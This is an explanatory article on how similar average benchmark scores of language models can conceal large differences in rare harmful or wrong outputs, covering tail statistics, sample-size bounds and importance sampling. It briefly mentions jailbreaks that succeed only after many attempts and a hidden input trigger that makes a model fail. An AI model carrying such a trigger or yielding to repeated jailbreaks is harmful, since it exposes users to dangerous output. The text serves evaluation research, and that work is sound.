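# How small average differences between AI models can hide large differences in rare failures

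## What does an average score leave out?

Developers compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A model's average score is its mean result over those items. An average is usually good enough for deciding which of two models writes better code or knows more chemistry. It is a poorer guide to rare failures, which are harmful or seriously wrong outputs that occur too seldom to show up reliably in an ordinary test set. Two models with almost the same average can be equally safe, or one can produce such outputs many times more often than the other.

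Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test results published with the model, gives the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, handled without helping to cause harm. On the company's consumer site, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Fable 5 scored 99.54%, with margins of error of 0.08 and 0.07 points. Suppose that a far worse failure, such as giving a complete recipe for a nerve agent, happened once in a million queries with one model and a hundred times in a million with the other. The two scores could look the same whichever model had the higher rate, because a margin of 0.08 points amounts to 800 responses in a million.

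### Elicitation probability, survival function and tail

A language model usually chooses each word by a weighted random draw, so the same query can produce different outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability p(x) as the probability that one output sampled for a query x shows a particular behaviour, such as giving working instructions for making chlorine gas. If one output in 500 contains the instructions, p(x) is 0.002. The person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts is usually called the judge.

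The queries come from an input distribution, the population of queries to which a failure rate refers. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over that population:

failure rate = E[p(x)]

A model's failure rate changes with the population it is measured on, even if the model stays the same. Software engineers have worked with this fact for decades. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people can run the same program and meet failures at different rates, because one of them keeps typing the input that triggers the fault. The rate also depends on wider conditions of use, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation on its consumer site. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 had tied with the system prompt, but without it their scores fell to 94.67% and 96.94%, which are failure rates of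 5.33% and 3.06%.

An average score leaves out how often a quantity exceeds a given threshold. The survival function gives this probability. For elicitation probabilities, it is S(t) = P(p(x) > t), where p(x) is the probability that query x produces the behaviour. If S(0.1) = 0.001, one query in a thousand produces the behaviour more than a tenth of the time. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond a high threshold, where the riskiest inputs or the most severe outputs lie.

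The average of p(x), the probability that a model fails on query x, equals the area under the survival function between 0 and 1, where the survival function gives the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds each threshold. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, prove the same identity for a model's probability of answering correctly. The average therefore determines the area under the curve but not its shape. The curve can start high and drop immediately (many queries, each with a tiny chance of failure), or start very low and extend far to the right (a handful of queries that fail nearly every time).

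### Unusual inputs and unlucky samples

Failures can be rare because few inputs cause them or because each input causes them only occasionally. Imagine that models A and B each produce harmful output in 1% of their responses to a set of harmful requests. Model A always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with any request. Sending each request once gives a failure rate of about 1% for both models. If each request is sent a hundred times, A still complies with only 1% of them, but B complies at least once with about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The share of requests that draw at least one harmful response is the success at k attempts, here with k = 100.

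Real models show both patterns. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated school arithmetic problems from templates with changeable names and numbers. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred on problems containing the fraction 2/7. In other cases, failures come mostly from unlucky samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests with one answer per request, and to 74.0% with 10,000 answers per request.

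Both sources can also be present in a single, steady average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five responses per prompt, 0.63% of responses were unsafe, and 84 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. A separate run with 150 responses per prompt gave the same 0.63%, but 290 prompts produced at least one. More prompts failed in the larger run because a prompt that elicits an unsafe response with probability p produces none in N samples with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, that probability is 95% for five samples and 22% for 150.

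These figures imply that the deeper run produced roughly 5,400 unsafe responses, all from about 5% of the prompts, or about 19 per failing prompt. It is less certain how many of the extra prompts are real failures. The automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses, and failures are so rare that even occasional false alarms would make up a noticeable share of the count.

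The rise from 84 to 290 also doesn't mean that the model became more dangerous, because a count of failing inputs is not a failure rate. Zhao cites an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

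### Three ways an average can mislead

When two models are both nearly perfect, a tiny difference in their average scores can hide a large ratio between their failure rates. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails 10 times. Their scores differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the first model fails a hundred times as often. The same gap matters little in the middle of the scale, where failure rates of 50% and 49.9% are practically equal. Actual differences near the top are often less dramatic than these round numbers suggest. On one arithmetic template, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% for two models that both exceeded 99.9% accuracy, a ratio of 2.4.

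If a benchmark counts the dangerous event itself, subtracting the average score from 100% gives that event's rate over the test's queries, and only sampling error can hide a difference between models. In Anthropic's table, the event is a response that helps with the requested harm. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.54% on the consumer site and Fable 5 scored 99.54%, so Opus 5 failed about three times as often on that test (1.46% against 0.46%).

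Sampling error makes rare failures hard to measure. The standard error of a failure rate p measured on n independent queries is √(p(1 − p)/n). Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million answers. The test's queries must also resemble the ones that matter, and developers often deliberately choose queries that don't. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports safety results on conversations picked because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

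An average can also mislead because the same total can be spread differently across queries, as it was with models A and B. Faghih and colleagues tested for this by rewording benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Two small Meta models, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, had average scores within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But LLaMA-3 led by 10.0 points when a model had to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, and trailed by 9.3 points when it needed only one. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half changed order between the two criteria. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs.

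Those are ordinary wrong answers, far more common than one in a million, so they show that the spread can vary independently of the average, but not how much it varies among rare failures. The same logic applies in reverse to harmful requests, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The rewordings also make it harder to separate unusual inputs from unlucky samples. In 11 of 12 settings, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. An everyday request may fail when phrased unusually, and repeating the original wording will not reveal that failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, tests for both unusual inputs and unlucky samples by combining repeated tries with families of four related prompts.

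An average score also leaves out how severe the errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades factual errors on a scale from 0 for a correct response to 4 for confident fabrication. Two models that each get 100 out of 10,000 questions wrong have the same accuracy, even if one makes minor errors graded 0.5 and the other invents its wrong answers. Averaging the severity grades helps only partly, because 100 errors of grade 1 and 25 errors of grade 4 give the same average over 10,000 questions.

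Anthropic's harmlessness test has this limitation by design. The company grades conservatively, and many of the responses it marked down actively discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. A nerve agent recipe would have counted as one failure, the same as that answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries handle this problem by setting a target probability specifically for catastrophic failures.

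### The arithmetic of scale

Even a model with a very low failure rate will fail if enough people use it. With n independent queries, each of which fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of failures is np. Let p be one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries then has a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so 999 such tests in 1,000 come back clean. In a deployment of a billion queries the expected number of failures is 1,000, and the chance of escaping them all is about e^(−1000), which is zero for any practical purpose.

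A second model might fail only once in a hundred million queries. It too will almost certainly pass the 1,000-query test without a failure, and it will then fail about 10 times in the billion. Both developers would report a perfect score. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% would get that score only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score is strong evidence against a rate that high. But 0.3% is 3,000 times the first model's rate of one in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at that lower rate, a tester needs about three million queries. Because of difficulties like this, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one.

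A billion queries is a realistic assumption. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* estimates that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or a billion about every ten hours. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in use. This can happen without any change in the kind of queries, so the paper separates the effect of scale from distribution shift, a difference between the queries used in testing and those met in use.

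Real queries differ in their elicitation probabilities. For queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). But if each query is drawn independently from the input distribution and gets one answer, the simple formula still holds exactly, with the average elicitation probability as p. Under those conditions, models A and B are equally dangerous, and the average failure rate is enough to calculate the risk.

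The two cases are no longer equivalent when queries repeat. Suppose the billion queries consist of a million different ones, each sent 1,000 times. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time because of an unlucky sample, failures are practically certain and occur at a low, steady rate. If instead one in a million possible queries fails every time and the others never do, there is a 37% chance that the million include no such query and nothing fails. Otherwise, at least one query fails all 1,000 times. The expected number of failures is 1,000 in both cases.

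## When does a small gap in averages become a large gap in the tail?

Two models with nearly equal averages can have very different tails, because an average fixes the area under a survival function but not its shape. The difference is easier to work out from a risk score, which measures how close an input brings a model to failure, than from a verdict of "failed" or "did not fail". In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use such scores to study rare failures. One example is the elicitation probability, and the severity of an output can also serve as a risk score.

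Give two models, C and D, the same inputs, and let S_C(t) and S_D(t) be the shares of inputs whose risk scores exceed a threshold t. The tail ratio is

R(t) = S_D(t) / S_C(t)

If R(t) is 10, D exceeds the threshold ten times as often as C.

### Shifting every score

Suppose that D's scores have the same distribution as C's, moved up by an amount δ. D then exceeds t exactly as often as C exceeds t − δ, and for a small shift

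R(t) ≈ exp(δ × h(t))

Here h(t) is the hazard rate, which measures how steeply the logarithm of C's survival function falls at t. Where the curve falls steeply, moving it slightly to the right greatly increases the share of inputs beyond a fixed threshold.

A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution falls more and more steeply. If C's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the hazard rate at a high threshold t is roughly t, so the ratio grows roughly as exp(δt). If D's mean is 0.2, C exceeds a threshold of 3 on one input in 741 and D on one in 391, a ratio of 1.9. At a threshold of 5, the frequencies are one in 3.5 million and one in 1.3 million, a ratio of 2.8.

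An exponential tail, S(t) = exp(−t/s), has a constant hazard rate of 1/s, so a shift multiplies the frequency by the same factor at every threshold. With s = 1 and a shift of 0.2, that factor is 1.22, whether the event happens once in a hundred inputs or once in a billion. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line for an exponential tail, but not for a Gaussian or power-law tail. If two models' exponential tails differ only by a shift, their lines are parallel.

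For a power-law tail, S(t) = (b/t)^α with minimum b and exponent α, the hazard rate is α/t. This falls towards zero as t grows, and so does the proportional effect of a shift in the mean. With α = 3 and b = 1, raising every score by 0.2 standard deviations makes scores beyond 10 about 5% more frequent, but scores beyond 100 only 0.5% more frequent.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is also bigger than it sounds. On a benchmark that marks an answer wrong whenever a Gaussian risk score exceeds 0, model C gets 50% of the items wrong and a model shifted by 0.2 gets 58% wrong. A gap of 0.1 percentage points on this benchmark corresponds to a shift of only 0.0025, which makes scores above 5 about 1.3% more frequent. Making them ten times as frequent would take a shift of about 0.46, and the error rates would then be far apart, at 50% and 68%. Near the ends of the scale, a small gap can correspond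 to a larger shift. For example, error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% are about 0.21 standard deviations apart. But if two models get middling scores and differ only by a shift in a Gaussian risk score, nearly equal averages mean nearly equal tails, at least out to thresholds around 5.

### Same mean, wider spread

Now give both models a mean of 0, and let D have a standard deviation σ of 1.2 instead of 1. The imaginary benchmark gives both models exactly 50%. For Gaussian scores the tail ratio is approximately

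R(t) ≈ σ × exp[(t²/2)(1 − 1/σ²)]

Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the tail probability by 4.6 at threshold 3 and by about 54 at threshold 5. The ratio grows this quickly because its exponent contains the square of the threshold, whereas the formula for a shift in the mean contains the threshold itself. At any threshold above 1.2, this change in standard deviation raises the tail probability more than a shift of 0.2 in the mean does.

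A smaller spread can also counteract a higher mean. *Changes in Extreme Warm and Cold Temperatures* (Sardeshmukh, Compo and colleagues, 2015) calculates that a 25% smaller standard deviation can completely offset a rise of half a standard deviation in the mean. For a Gaussian, the two changes cancel exactly at a threshold two original standard deviations above the original mean. At three standard deviations, the distribution with the higher mean produces fewer than a third as many extremes as the original. If the scores measured risk, the model with the worse average would be safer in the far tail.

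The table compares these effects across three distribution shapes. Each threshold is the value that C exceeds on either one input in a thousand or one in a million. D has either a mean 0.2 standard deviations higher than C's, or the same mean and a 20% larger standard deviation.

| Shape of tail | Higher mean, 1 in 1,000 | Higher mean, 1 in a million | Wider spread, 1 in 1,000 | Wider spread, 1 in a million |
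|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 37 |
| Exponential | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Power law (exponent 3) | 1.05 | 1.005 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The lightest tail reacts most to a small stretch. In a Gaussian tail, scores just beyond a high threshold are already far rarer than scores at it, so a small stretch pushes many more inputs past the threshold than were there before. The power-law tail already has many inputs beyond any threshold, and stretching it by 20% raises their number by a factor of at most 1.2³, or about 1.7.

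### Power laws with different exponents

For power laws, the difference that matters is in the exponent. Let C's severity scores have an exponent of 3 and a minimum of 1, and D's an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum of 0.9. (In extreme-value theory the tail index is one divided by the exponent, so these are indices of 0.33 and 0.4.) The mean of a power law is αb/(α − 1), which is 1.5 for both models. The tail ratio is

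R(t) = 0.9^2.5 × t^0.5 ≈ 0.77 × √t

D's scores exceed 100 about 7.7 times as often as C's and exceed 1,000 about 24 times as often, and this ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises.

D looks milder than C on most inputs. Its median score is 1.19, against 1.26 for C, and its scores exceed any threshold between 1 and about 1.7 less often. Only about a fifth of scores are higher than that. A test with 1,000 inputs would produce, on average, one score above 10 from C and 2.4 from D, too few to tell the models apart.

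Making D safer on average may not fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that safety training that lowers every score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. If training halved all of D's scores, its mean would fall to 0.75, half of C's, but D would still exceed 1,000 about four times as often as C.

### A rare trigger

All the distributions so far are smooth, and the tail continues a pattern that already exists among ordinary inputs. A mixture has no such continuity. Suppose that D behaves exactly like C, except that one input in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes D fail half the time. The trigger might be an odd string of characters or an unusual combination of topics. It raises D's average failure rate by

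0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005

which is 0.0005 percentage points. In a billion queries, it causes about 5,000 failures. A test with 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of not including the trigger at all, and a tester would need about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including it once.

The tail ratio changes suddenly. If C's elicitation probability is above 0.4 on one input in a billion, D's is above 0.4 on about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often. Scores on ordinary inputs don't show this difference, because both models behave identically on them.

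A hidden trigger makes a large relative difference between C and D only when ordinary inputs very rarely cause the same failure. If ordinary inputs cause it once in ten million queries, C fails about 100 times in a billion queries and D about 5,100 times. If they cause it once in a thousand queries, C fails about a million times in a billion, and D's extra 5,000 failures are an increase of half a percent.

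There are reasons to expect such mixtures in language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that training minimises the expected loss, an average of the model's errors, which leaves models prone to very bad outputs on a few rare inputs. In the example above, the trigger inputs make up one part in 100,000 of that average, so fixing them would lower it very little. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the prompts and test cases that models fail usually come in groups, each built around one type of attack or fault.

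They also built a small mixture of grid mazes in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps. About 0.15% of the mazes contain many traps, and the rest have none. On average, a set of 96 mazes contains about 0.15 mazes with traps, while a set of 1,920 contains about three. They chose these numbers so that the smaller set would usually contain no mazes with traps. The experiment therefore shows what follows if a mixture exists, but not how often real models have one.

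Measures that compare whole distributions can also miss differences in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures, yet the score that one input in n exceeds can differ between them by any amount once n is large enough. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reflects how easily one could tell the distributions apart from samples. The other, the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that the scores in one distribution must move to match the other. In the trigger example, moving one score in 100,000 by about half a point gives a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.000005.

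### What a low average risk rules out

There is a limit to how much an average can hide. Take all queries whose elicitation probability is at least t. They contribute at least t times their share of queries to the average, and the other queries can't contribute less than zero. The share is therefore at most the average divided by t. This is Markov's inequality:

P(p(x) ≥ t) ≤ E[p(x)] / t

With an average failure rate of 0.000005, at most one query in 100,000 can fail half the time or more. If C never fails, D in the trigger example reaches this limit. An average failure rate of one in a billion would rule out such a trigger, because at most one query in 500 million could then fail half the time or more.

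Markov's inequality bounds each tail only from above, so it doesn't limit the ratio between two tails. A model with a 0.000005 probability of failing on each query has the same average failure rate as the model with the trigger, but it doesn't fail half the time on any query.

The ceiling also depends on how accurately the tester can estimate the average. If a model answers 3,000 random queries without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its average failure rate is below about 0.1%. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.2% of queries then have a failure rate of 50% or more, which could still be two million queries in a billion.

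For severity scores without an upper limit, the bound is usually loose. The power laws above both have a mean of 1.5, so at most 1.5% of scores, or 15,000 in a million, can exceed 100. The actual numbers are 1 and 7.7 in a million. The bound can still be loose when the standard deviation is also known. By Cantelli's inequality, a relative of Markov's, at most one score in 26 can lie five or more standard deviations above the mean, but for a Gaussian the proportion is one in 3.5 million. Narrowing the bound that much requires an assumption about the distribution's shape, which is the hardest thing to check with a small test.

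### Earlier versions of the argument

Climate scientists met the same problem when studying heat waves. *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013) summarises Katz and Brown's general result from 1992 that the more extreme an event is, the more a change in variability matters relative to a change in the mean. A small rise in the mean of a distribution increases the probability of exceeding a threshold in proportion to the height of the curve at that threshold. An equal rise in the standard deviation increases the probability by that same amount multiplied by the threshold's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A small change in spread therefore has five times the effect of an equal change in the mean at five standard deviations, but less effect than the change in the mean within one standard deviation.

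This result is about sensitivity and doesn't establish which change caused a given set of extremes. The IPCC's Working Group I, which assesses the physical science for the United Nations climate panel, added in 2001 that the contributions of the mean and the standard deviation depend on how much each changes. For an event three standard deviations out, a rise of 0.3 in the mean has more effect than a rise of 0.05 in the standard deviation, even though a small change in the standard deviation has three times the effect of an equal change in the mean.

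Studies of actual heat extremes disagree about whether changes in the mean are enough to explain them. The 2013 review cites Della-Marta and colleagues, who studied a century of European summer temperatures and whose estimated trends in the hottest days would have been 14 to 60% lower if they had considered only the mean. It also cites Schär and colleagues, who found the 2003 European heat wave extremely unlikely under a change in the mean alone. A recent increase in variability could explain the heat wave, but so could temperatures that never followed a Gaussian. Rhines and Huybers, however, attributed the frequency of summer extremes to the mean. Sardeshmukh and colleagues compared the first half of the twentieth century with the five decades to 2009 and found that weekly extremes in the tropics changed about as much as expected from the shift in the mean. Elsewhere they generally did not,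 and in some regions warm extremes became less frequent although the mean had risen.

Pooling can make a distribution look wider than any of its parts. In the discussion below the 2013 review, its author cites a paper by Hansen and colleagues that combined temperatures from many regions. High latitudes warmed faster than low ones, which widened the combined distribution and made the weather look more variable. The same can happen with a benchmark that combines several kinds of request. A model may look erratic only because it handles one kind worse than the others.

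In public health, by contrast, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that a population's average blood pressure or weight largely determines how many people have dangerously high values, so doctors should pay attention to whole populations as well as to the sick people in them. *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys* (Razak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence that Rose and Simon Day later gathered from an international study. The correlation between a population's mean and the share of people with high values was 0.94 for body mass index and 0.97 for alcohol intake. Rose attributed this to populations shifting as a whole while their spread stays stable, a condition under which the average is a good guide to the tail.

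Rose also observed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, although the risk for mothers aged 40 to 44 was almost 19 times as high. These cases come mostly from the middle of the distribution, like the failures that ordinary inputs cause once in a thousand queries.

Razak and colleagues tested the link between mean and tail on 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries. Average body mass index accounted for 93% of the variation between countries in obesity rates, but only 38% of the variation in rates of severe underweight. Part of this contrast may arise because obesity is common enough to affect the average itself and severe underweight is not. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same contrast appeared between conditions of similar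 frequency. An earlier paper, *The Idea of Uniform Change* (Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian, 2016), disputes the assumption of stable spread, with considerable evidence that body mass distributions have widened over time. When a distribution widens, its average can predict one tail well and the other badly.

### When the argument applies to models

Comparing two models requires a common scale, just as a degree of temperature means the same thing in 1901 and 2009 and body mass index means the same thing in every country. Both models must receive inputs from the same distribution, and the same judge must score their outputs against the same threshold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) provides such a scale by specifying one distribution of prompts and estimating, for ten models with publicly available weights, the probability of severe responses on two criteria.

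Even with the same inputs and judge, whether a gap in averages looks small depends on the scale. Suppose that model C has an elicitation probability of 1% on every query, while model D has 2% on half of them and one in a million on the rest. Their average probabilities are practically equal. If a researcher averages the base-10 logarithms of the probabilities instead, C gets −2 and D about −3.85, so D looks about 70 times safer. The share of queries above any given probability is the same on both scales, because the threshold is converted along with the scores. The tail ratio therefore doesn't depend on the scale, but two models with different tails can have equal means on one scale and unequal means on another.

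Whether a tail is called Gaussian or power-law also depends on the scale. A probability can't exceed 1, so no elicitation probability literally has either kind of tail. Those shapes can only describe a transformed score or an open-ended measure of severity. Zhou (2026) found in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that the apparent heavy tails of some toxicity scores disappeared after a change of scale.

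A test that finds no significant difference between two means doesn't establish that they are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Zhou instead requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within a tolerance fixed in advance, equivalent to about a 10% relative change in average toxicity. Three of the six pairs among four models met this standard, using 30,000 prompts per model, far more than most safety benchmarks contain.

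The argument also depends on a link between what the benchmark measures and the dangerous behaviour. All the ratios above compare the mean and the tail of the same quantity. A benchmark of chemistry knowledge measures a different quantity, and a higher score might come with more refusals of dangerous requests or with better instructions for making a poison. If the two quantities are unrelated, we can't infer anything about the tail from a gap on the benchmark, whether small or large. A test of refusals measures something closer to the dangerous behaviour, but it may still consist mostly of mild cases, as Anthropic's harmlessness test did with its answers about drug use.

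When the benchmark and the rare cases involve the same ability, researchers can measure how the gap between models changes. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests language models on words grouped by their frequency. On one of its tasks, the accuracy gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most common ones. An average dominated by common words would understate the gap on rare words. Some of the widening may be a ceiling effect, since models that handle nearly all common words correctly have little room to differ on them. These are also ordinary errors of competence, which are still frequent enough for researchers to count.

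For dangerous behaviour, the link between how a model acts on common inputs and how it acts on rare ones may be much weaker. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a forecast made from common inputs alone can't work when the model's behaviour on them tells us almost nothing about its behaviour on rare ones. A tester then has to find the rare inputs, or change the model so that its behaviour on common inputs becomes a better guide.

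## How much can two near-perfect scores differ?

A tester who wants to compare two near-perfect models needs to see several failures, and such models produce very few. Dividing the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by the failure rate p gives the relative error, which for small p is roughly

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures occur in the test. The expected number is np, where n is the number of samples and p is the failure rate. Measuring the rate to within 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, and measuring it to within 1% takes about 10,000. For an event with a probability of one in a million, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) calculate in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that 1% precision requires ten billion samples.

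Often a test produces no failures, and the estimated standard error is then zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which says that if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when np is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 0.5%.

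When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends only on the size of the test, however reliable the model is. Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in their trials. Regulatory guidance is to use the rule of three, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more frequent than they are.

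AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a newsletter post about AI agents, puts the accuracy needed for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 consecutive correct answers, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000. A model that only just meets either standard would pass its test about one time in 20.

Comparing two models takes a different calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer roughly

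n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Telling 99.9% accuracy from 99.999% takes about 8,000 questions per model. The worse model would then fail about eight times and the better one most likely never. Kim and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude difference, but it is a hundredfold one, which is why so few questions are enough. Telling a failure rate of two in 100,000 from one in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million questions per model.

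### Failures that cluster

Kim and colleagues looked for a way to measure such rates with fewer questions. They used nine templates based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In one template, someone mixes sugar and water in a given ratio to make a drink, and the person's name, the drink and the numbers can change. Each template yields about 100,000 problems, and a formula computes the right answer to each. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

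In this study, a failure is a majority vote that is wrong or tied. The number of votes ranged from 4 to 24. Voting removes many failures caused by unlucky samples and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. On a template about remora fish, Qwen's failure rate fell from 0.150% with four votes to 0.061% with 16.

The remaining failures often involved one particular value in the problem. When the sugar-and-water ratio contained a single cup of water, Qwen tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, although the problem required no conversion. These problems accounted for 86% of its failures on that template, and changing the names and drinks made little difference. On another template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, with the model answering that two sevenths of 84 is 12. For Gemini, 81% of the failures on a template about harvesting fruit involved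 a field of 35 hectares or square yards, and in one example the model multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly.

These are the most striking cases. Kim and colleagues measured how clustered the failures were using total variation distance, which is 0 when every value of a placeholder causes equally many failures and approaches 1 when a few values out of many cause them all. For the placeholder with the most clustered failures, the distance exceeded 0.85 in nine of 17 combinations of model and template. The lowest was 0.21, for Gemini on a problem about popcorn that it got wrong 2.6% of the time.

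### Sampling where the failures are

If a tester knows roughly where the failures are, sampling there saves a lot of work. Suppose that 1% of a template's problems contain the fraction 2/7, and that a model gets a tenth of those wrong and all other problems right. Its failure rate on the template is 0.1%. Among 1,000 problems drawn at random, about ten contain 2/7, so the tester can expect one failure.

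Now suppose that the tester puts 2/7 into half of the 1,000 problems. About 50 of those 500 fail. Problems with 2/7 are 50 times as common in this sample as in the template, so each failure counts as only 0.02:

50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001

The estimate is again 0.1%, but it is now based on about 50 failures instead of one. Its relative error is about 14%, compared with 100% for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 53 times as many problems to reach 14%.

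This technique is importance sampling. Let P be the input distribution, Q the distribution that the tester samples from, and f(x) the outcome for input x, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

E_P[f(x)] = E_Q[f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)]

The identity holds as long as Q gives some chance to every input that can fail. It also works for harmful outputs, although their causes are rarely as simple as a placeholder value. If the tester had used only problems with 2/7, the estimate would have left out any failures on other problems, and the results would not have shown the omission. Even with half the sample reserved for other problems, one unexpected failure among them would have a weight of 1.98 and triple the estimate.

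The ideal Q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur under P. A single draw would then give the exact failure rate, but constructing this Q requires knowing the failure rate in advance. The cross-entropy method, which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, explain with worked examples, approaches the ideal in rounds. It restricts the search to a simple family of distributions and looks for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal. Kim and colleagues used the family in which each placeholder varies independently of the others. Their procedure has six steps:

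1. Give all values of a placeholder the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of between 500 and 100,000 problems and pick out those that the model fails.
3. Calculate each value's share of the failures, weighting every failure by P/Q to correct for the values that earlier rounds made more common.
4. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards that share. If the batch contains no failures, leave the probabilities alone.
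5. Run steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.
6. Mix the result with the original distribution, which supplies between 10% and 50% of the final sample, and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The 2/7 template allows 31 fractions where 2/7 appears, so 2/7 starts out in about 3% of the problems. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, it ends up in just over half of the problems before the final mixing.

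The method can't learn anything until a batch contains a failure. Kroese and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to start with a threshold low enough that a tenth or a hundredth of the samples exceed it, then raise it in steps. De Boer and colleagues used this remedy to estimate the probability that the shortest route through a small network with random distances is at least 2 units long. They raised the threshold from 0.575 to 2 in five rounds of 1,000 samples. A final run of 100,000 samples put the probability at about 1.3 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Ordinary simulation took 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same precision. Answers in the arithmetic study are only right or wrong, so there is no intermediate threshold to start from, and the first failures have to turn up by chance.

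Kim and colleagues report a saving of up to 156 times, but that figure is an outlier from Gemini on the fruit template with 16 votes. With eight votes, the saving for Gemini on that template was 2.75 times. Across the 17 combinations, each at the highest number of votes and with 10% of the final sample from the original distribution, the median saving was 4.6 times. None of the other 16 exceeded 17.1 times, and there was no saving for Gemini on the popcorn template. The method helps most when a model fails rarely and its failures share a cause.

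### A gap of 0.036 percentage points

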